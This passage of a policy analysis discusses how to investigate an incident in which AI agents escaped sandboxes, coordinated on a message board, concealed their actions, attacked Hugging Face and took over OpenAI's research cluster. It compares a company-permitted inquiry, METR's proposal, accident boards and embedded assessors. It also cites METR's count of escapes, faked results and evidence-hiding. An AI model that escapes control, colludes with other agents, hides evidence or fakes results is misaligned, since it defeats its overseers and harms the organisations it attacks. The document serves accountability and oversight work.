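The inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt is the best test so far of a voluntary alternative. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there.

The return visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have missed agents that did something OpenAI had not thought to search for. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for use of the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well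 over 95% of the relevant messages.

OpenAI still decided what the inquiry covered. It limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escapes in May and the takeover of its research cluster on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the agents' models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the effect of the benchmark. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not ask why staff had let the suspicious run continue on 27 June.

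OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators were allowed to state whether important information was missing, and wrote that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. This is a useful safeguard because readers otherwise can't tell how much a redaction matters.

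The investigators took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit to a subtler pressure, which any investigator who needs an invitation will face. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

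The inquiry worked well within its permitted scope, giving the public a different explanation of the agents' motives from the one Hugging Face had inferred. But its two main sources were OpenAI's transcripts and a copy of the message board from OpenAI's proxy. The investigators did not analyse logs from Hugging Face, Modal, Modal's customer or Organization 1. They also did not try to confirm OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication.

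### METR's proposal

METR had published its own plan for such inquiries shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth. They would establish what the agent did and why, trace the behaviour to its training, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

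METR had already documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They include escapes from sandboxes, faked results and attempts to hide evidence. This count can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure of more than 80, because the two cover different companies and may define an incident differently. Still, the difference suggests that a total depends heavily on who is counting, which is a good reason for a common record.

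The July inquiry received only part of the access that METR recommends.

| What METR recommends | What the July inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
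| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test how the model would behave in similar situations.

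METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial ones to establish basic facts. As The Decoder describes it, even a full investigation would focus on one developer's models, staff and data. It would explain much better why the agents attacked, but it would not show what Modal's customer could have noticed or why Hugging Face's alert didn't page anyone.

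### Accident boards and embedded assessors

Aviation has a model for investigating incidents that involve several organisations. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence from an airline, a manufacturer, a maintenance firm and a public agency in the same case. It invites some of them to contribute technical staff but writes its own conclusions. It issues recommendations rather than fines, and nobody can use its findings about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

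The board has also investigated automated systems, including an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It faulted the safety driver's inattention, Uber's risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's oversight of testing. An inquiry limited to Uber's records would have been less likely to criticise the state.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the stolen Microsoft key, was the nearest equivalent for computer security. It combined evidence from Microsoft and its customers, but it could not issue subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

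AI companies have begun to admit outside assessors for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

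An assessor already inside OpenAI in June could have asked about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Wijk and colleagues arrived after it. But each agreement covers only one company. METR works in both companies, so it might recognise a pattern that appears in both, as Irregular did when several laboratories' models attacked the same domain. Its confidentiality terms might not let it warn one company about the other, though, and neither agreement lets it see what happens at a hub or a benchmark host.

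The auditors required by the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, will have a similar limit. According to a Reuters story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog are not among them.

### Should access be compulsory?

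A board for AI incidents would need the power to demand evidence from every owner, including those that had done nothing wrong. Companies would resist for the same reasons they are wary of sharing voluntarily, mainly trade secrets and their users' privacy. The July inquiry suggests that these concerns are manageable, since investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and still published detailed conclusions. A board could work the same way at each company, so it would not need a central store of logs. But it should make the final decision on redactions, because the companies under investigation have an interest in the result.

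Compulsion might also make companies less candid. If investigators can obtain anything that staff write down, staff may write less, and a company that would otherwise have searched its old transcripts, as Anthropic did, may decide not to. California's suit lends some support to this worry, because OpenAI had published a long technical report before the state sued. The usual remedy is to separate learning from punishment, as aviation does by keeping the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The EU's code takes a small step in this direction by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither arrangement protects a company from a regulator that gathers its own evidence, and victims would reasonably object if either did.

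Small operators have a different complaint, which is the cost of answering a demand for records. The unidentified customer who put CyberGym on Modal's machines may have no lawyers or security staff, and answering could cost more than the application was worth. A board could limit its demands to particular machines and dates, or copy the logs itself.

A subpoena cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. The EU's code warns that information about an incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company becomes aware of the incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI saved evidence from the Modal container and the Organization 1 account only because they found it in time by chance. Requiring owners to preserve logs as soon as they learn of an attack would burden them much less than requiring a full investigation, but someone would first have to tell the other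 owners about the attack.
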